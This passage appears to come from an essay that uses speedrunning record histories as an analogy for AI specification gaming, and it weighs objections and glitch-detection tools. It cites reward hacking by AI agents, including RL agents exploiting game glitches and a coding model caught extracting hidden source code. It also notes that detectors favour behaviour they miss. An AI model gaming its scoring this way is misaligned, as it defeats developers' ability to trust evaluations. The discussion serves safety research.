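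Forecasts were no better once the new technique was in use. When the runner Daniel Baamonde finished in under eight minutes in February 2020, he told Kotaku that this "may very well be the last minute barrier the game sees". But ZeldaSpeedRuns lists a 7:09 from February 2021 and a 3:54 from October 2022. Even forecasts about ordinary refinement could be too cautious. According to Lett's *Ocarina of Time Any% Speedrun is Once Again Broken* (2015), the runner skater82297 said nobody would finish in under 18 minutes, then did it himself in 17:47. These are only a few forecasts, and writers are more likely to recall the ones that failed.

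For *Super Mario Bros.*, the forecaster could use both the record times and a supposed limit of 4:54.265, set by Maru370's 2019 tool-assisted run. The table compares forecasts for both games. The straight-line forecasts assume that the record keeps falling at its earlier pace.

| Game | Basis of the forecast | For | Forecast | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ocarina of Time* | No change from July 2019 | August 2024 | 16:58 | 3:47.900 |
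| *Ocarina of Time* | Straight line, 2014 to 2019 | August 2024 | 15:44 | 3:47.900 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Straight line, 2007 to 2018 | October 2026 | 4:52.8 | 4:54.299 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Ever smaller gains towards the tool-assisted time | October 2026 | Just above 4:54.265 | 4:54.299 |

The straight-line forecast also fails for *Super Mario Bros.*, but in the opposite direction, because it gives a time faster than the supposed limit. The forecast of ever smaller gains did very well. Since Kosmic's record of September 2018, runners have closed 98% of the gap to the tool-assisted time, and nobody has beaten that time. Game Informer's *Niftski Breaks The Super Mario Bros. Speedrun Record With A Perfect Run* (2021) called a 4:54.948 run perfect, but runners have since taken 0.65 seconds off it.

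A tool-assisted time is a good guide only if its makers already know all the important tricks, and in *Ocarina of Time* they didn't. One of them wrote on TASVideos, "We all thought Ganondoor would remain the fastest way to beat the game", in the notes to a run that was 13 minutes 32 seconds faster than the site's previous official submission. In 2023, GamesRadar+ called 4:54.26 perfection in *Super Mario Bros.* "barring any major new discoveries", the same condition Zelda Universe had attached to its forecast. Players of *Super Mario Bros.* later made a major discovery, but it didn't save any time.

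The two games' histories might have helped a forecaster tell them apart in 2019. New kinds of exploit had already transformed the *Ocarina of Time* record twice, in 2008 and 2012. Two such changes in 21 years suggest roughly a one in ten chance of another in any given year. A forecaster who allowed for this would still have expected small improvements, but would have been only mildly surprised by the events of 2020. This method only helps after a game's record has already changed in this way. In 2005 the same forecaster would have counted no such changes in seven years and might have concluded that the risk was small.

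### Objections to the analogy

A commenter on Bailey's note objected that glitch hunters learn about a game from outside it, by reading its code and watching its memory, which an AI system inside a simulated world cannot do. Another commenter replied that evolutionary methods and reinforcement learning are famous for finding glitches from inside a game. The *Q\*bert* malfunction is an example. The reply also mentions chess endgame databases, which contain perfect play for positions with few pieces, but they are a weaker example because every move in them is legal.

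None of the agents trained inside games found anything as deep as code execution, so trial and error may not be enough to find the deepest exploits. Savestate, who worked on Triforce%, told Digital Trends that the community had built programs to simulate different arrangements of the game's memory. This objection limits the argument from speedrunning to optimisers that can study the system that scores them. Some coding models can already do this, including one that METR caught extracting hidden source code.

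Old consoles also lack the defences of modern computers, so code execution on them is a poor guide to how often modern systems will fail in the same way. But the argument doesn't depend on corrupted memory. Players of *Super Mario 64* skipped all its stars by exploiting how the game handles movement and progress, and the traffic agent that stopped on the slip road only used its brakes.

The lack of patches is a more serious difference. MediaCommons' *The Life and Death of Ocarina of Time Speedrunning* observes that a good speedrunning game "almost requires an absentee developer", because developers of other competitive games would remove the exploits at once. AI developers can likewise correct a reward or a test when they notice an exploit. If they do so quickly, they may never face the equivalent of 20 years of uninterrupted search. This makes the speedrunning record a weaker guide to AI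 systems that people watch closely.

Patching doesn't remove the problem, though, because developers can only fix what they notice, and the rules usually stay the same between patches. The seekers in hide-and-seek learned to ride boxes within a single experiment. An AI system can make far more attempts in a week than a community of runners, so even a short interval between patches may allow a long search.

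The argument's only conclusion is that a small gap may become large, and one real case is enough to show that. Any claim about how often extrapolation fails faces a strong objection, because the famous cases are a selected sample.

Although a training process doesn't look for exploits on purpose, as speedrunners do, it will still reinforce one that happens to earn a high score, as it did with the agents in the Atari games. The difference in intention may matter more for language models, which can follow an instruction not to cheat, as GPT-5 did on one set of tasks when the instruction was worded strictly enough. The argument from speedrunning is therefore weaker for systems that reliably follow such instructions, but results from testing whether models follow them at one level of capability would also have to be extrapolated to stronger models.

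Runners are also less single-minded than the objection suggests. According to Digital Trends, any% is the only category on the main *Ocarina of Time* leaderboards that allows code execution. A system that simply maximised its score would have no reason to give up an exploit to keep a category interesting.

The strongest objection to the speedrunning story is that a deeper exploit may not raise the score. Code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* is slower than playing through the levels, and in *Ocarina of Time* runners seem to have replaced it with a shallower exploit. So the record supports the modest claim that an optimiser uses whatever scores best, which is sometimes a new kind of exploit. It doesn't support the claim that harder optimisation leads to ever deeper exploits. Even a shallow exploit can greatly widen the gap between proxy and goal.

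### Extrapolation can fail, but will it?

The weak conclusion, that extrapolation can fail without warning in the measurements, holds despite all of these objections. It matters because a developer who finds that scores closely track real quality across a series of small models may easily assume that the same will be true of a much larger one. The history of *Ocarina of Time* shows that a long, smooth series is not enough to justify this assumption.

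The speedrunning record is far from showing that extrapolation from weak optimisers to strong ones generally fails. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, failure requires a boundary *a*, a search that crosses it, and a much worse relationship between the metric and the goal on the other side. In *Super Mario Bros.*, code execution loses time, so a search for speed never crosses that boundary. Erdil and Sevilla also saw trend breaks in only a few of their 25 categories, and allowing for breaks that the categories hide doesn't change the conclusion.

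The speedrunning record tells us little about how likely a failure is in a particular case, beyond giving a reason not to put the probability at zero. Erdil and Sevilla had hoped that series of speedrunning records would help show whether AI will advance gradually or in sudden jumps, but they found too few trend breaks to model. A developer would learn more about the risk from how a particular system works than from the average game.

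### Detecting glitches instead of predicting them

Recognising a new kind of exploit when it happens may be easier than predicting it. *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a post on a forum about AI risk, proposes a tool that would watch any game's memory and block glitches automatically. Its central claim is that a tool that worked for games in general would probably also work for reinforcement learning with advanced AI, as long as the AI was not superintelligent.

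The post's scoring rule gives the tool 10 points times the importance of each glitch it blocks, and subtracts 5 points times the benefit of any clever but legitimate play it blocks. The tool also loses points if it slows the game down or needs many hours of example runs. An unplayable game scores −1. Without the penalty for blocking clever play, a tool could do well by forbidding everything unusual.

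The author, who had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier, gave an 80% chance that it was worth doing, a 25% chance that someone could build a general tool, and a 50% chance that the methods would transfer to AI training. If the last figure assumes that the tool works, the chance of both a working tool and transfer to AI training is about one in eight.

When a commenter called the tool practically impossible, the author suggested finding where a game stores the player's position, score and inventory, and watching for sudden changes. This would catch Link jumping from the Deku Tree to Ganon's tower, even if nobody had seen a wrong warp before. But it would also flag the warp zones Nintendo built into *Super Mario Bros.*, and it would probably miss Mario using a rabbit to slip a few pixels through a door. It would also miss the car that stops on the slip road, because nothing there changes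 suddenly. Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compared an agent with a trusted one, also each failed on at least one objective.

Another commenter pointed out that developers already train AI systems on people's judgements. If such training can teach a system what people mean by a glitch, the commenter argued, developers could apply it to the AI directly, and if it can't, the tool won't work either. The author accepted that this might be right but thought the tool could still be a useful addition because it would have different weaknesses.

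A detector is also a fixed set of rules, so penalising a system when the detector catches it favours behaviour that the detector misses. The author conceded that someone could easily design a game to defeat the tool, but cared about whether an agent could easily defeat it in an ordinary game.
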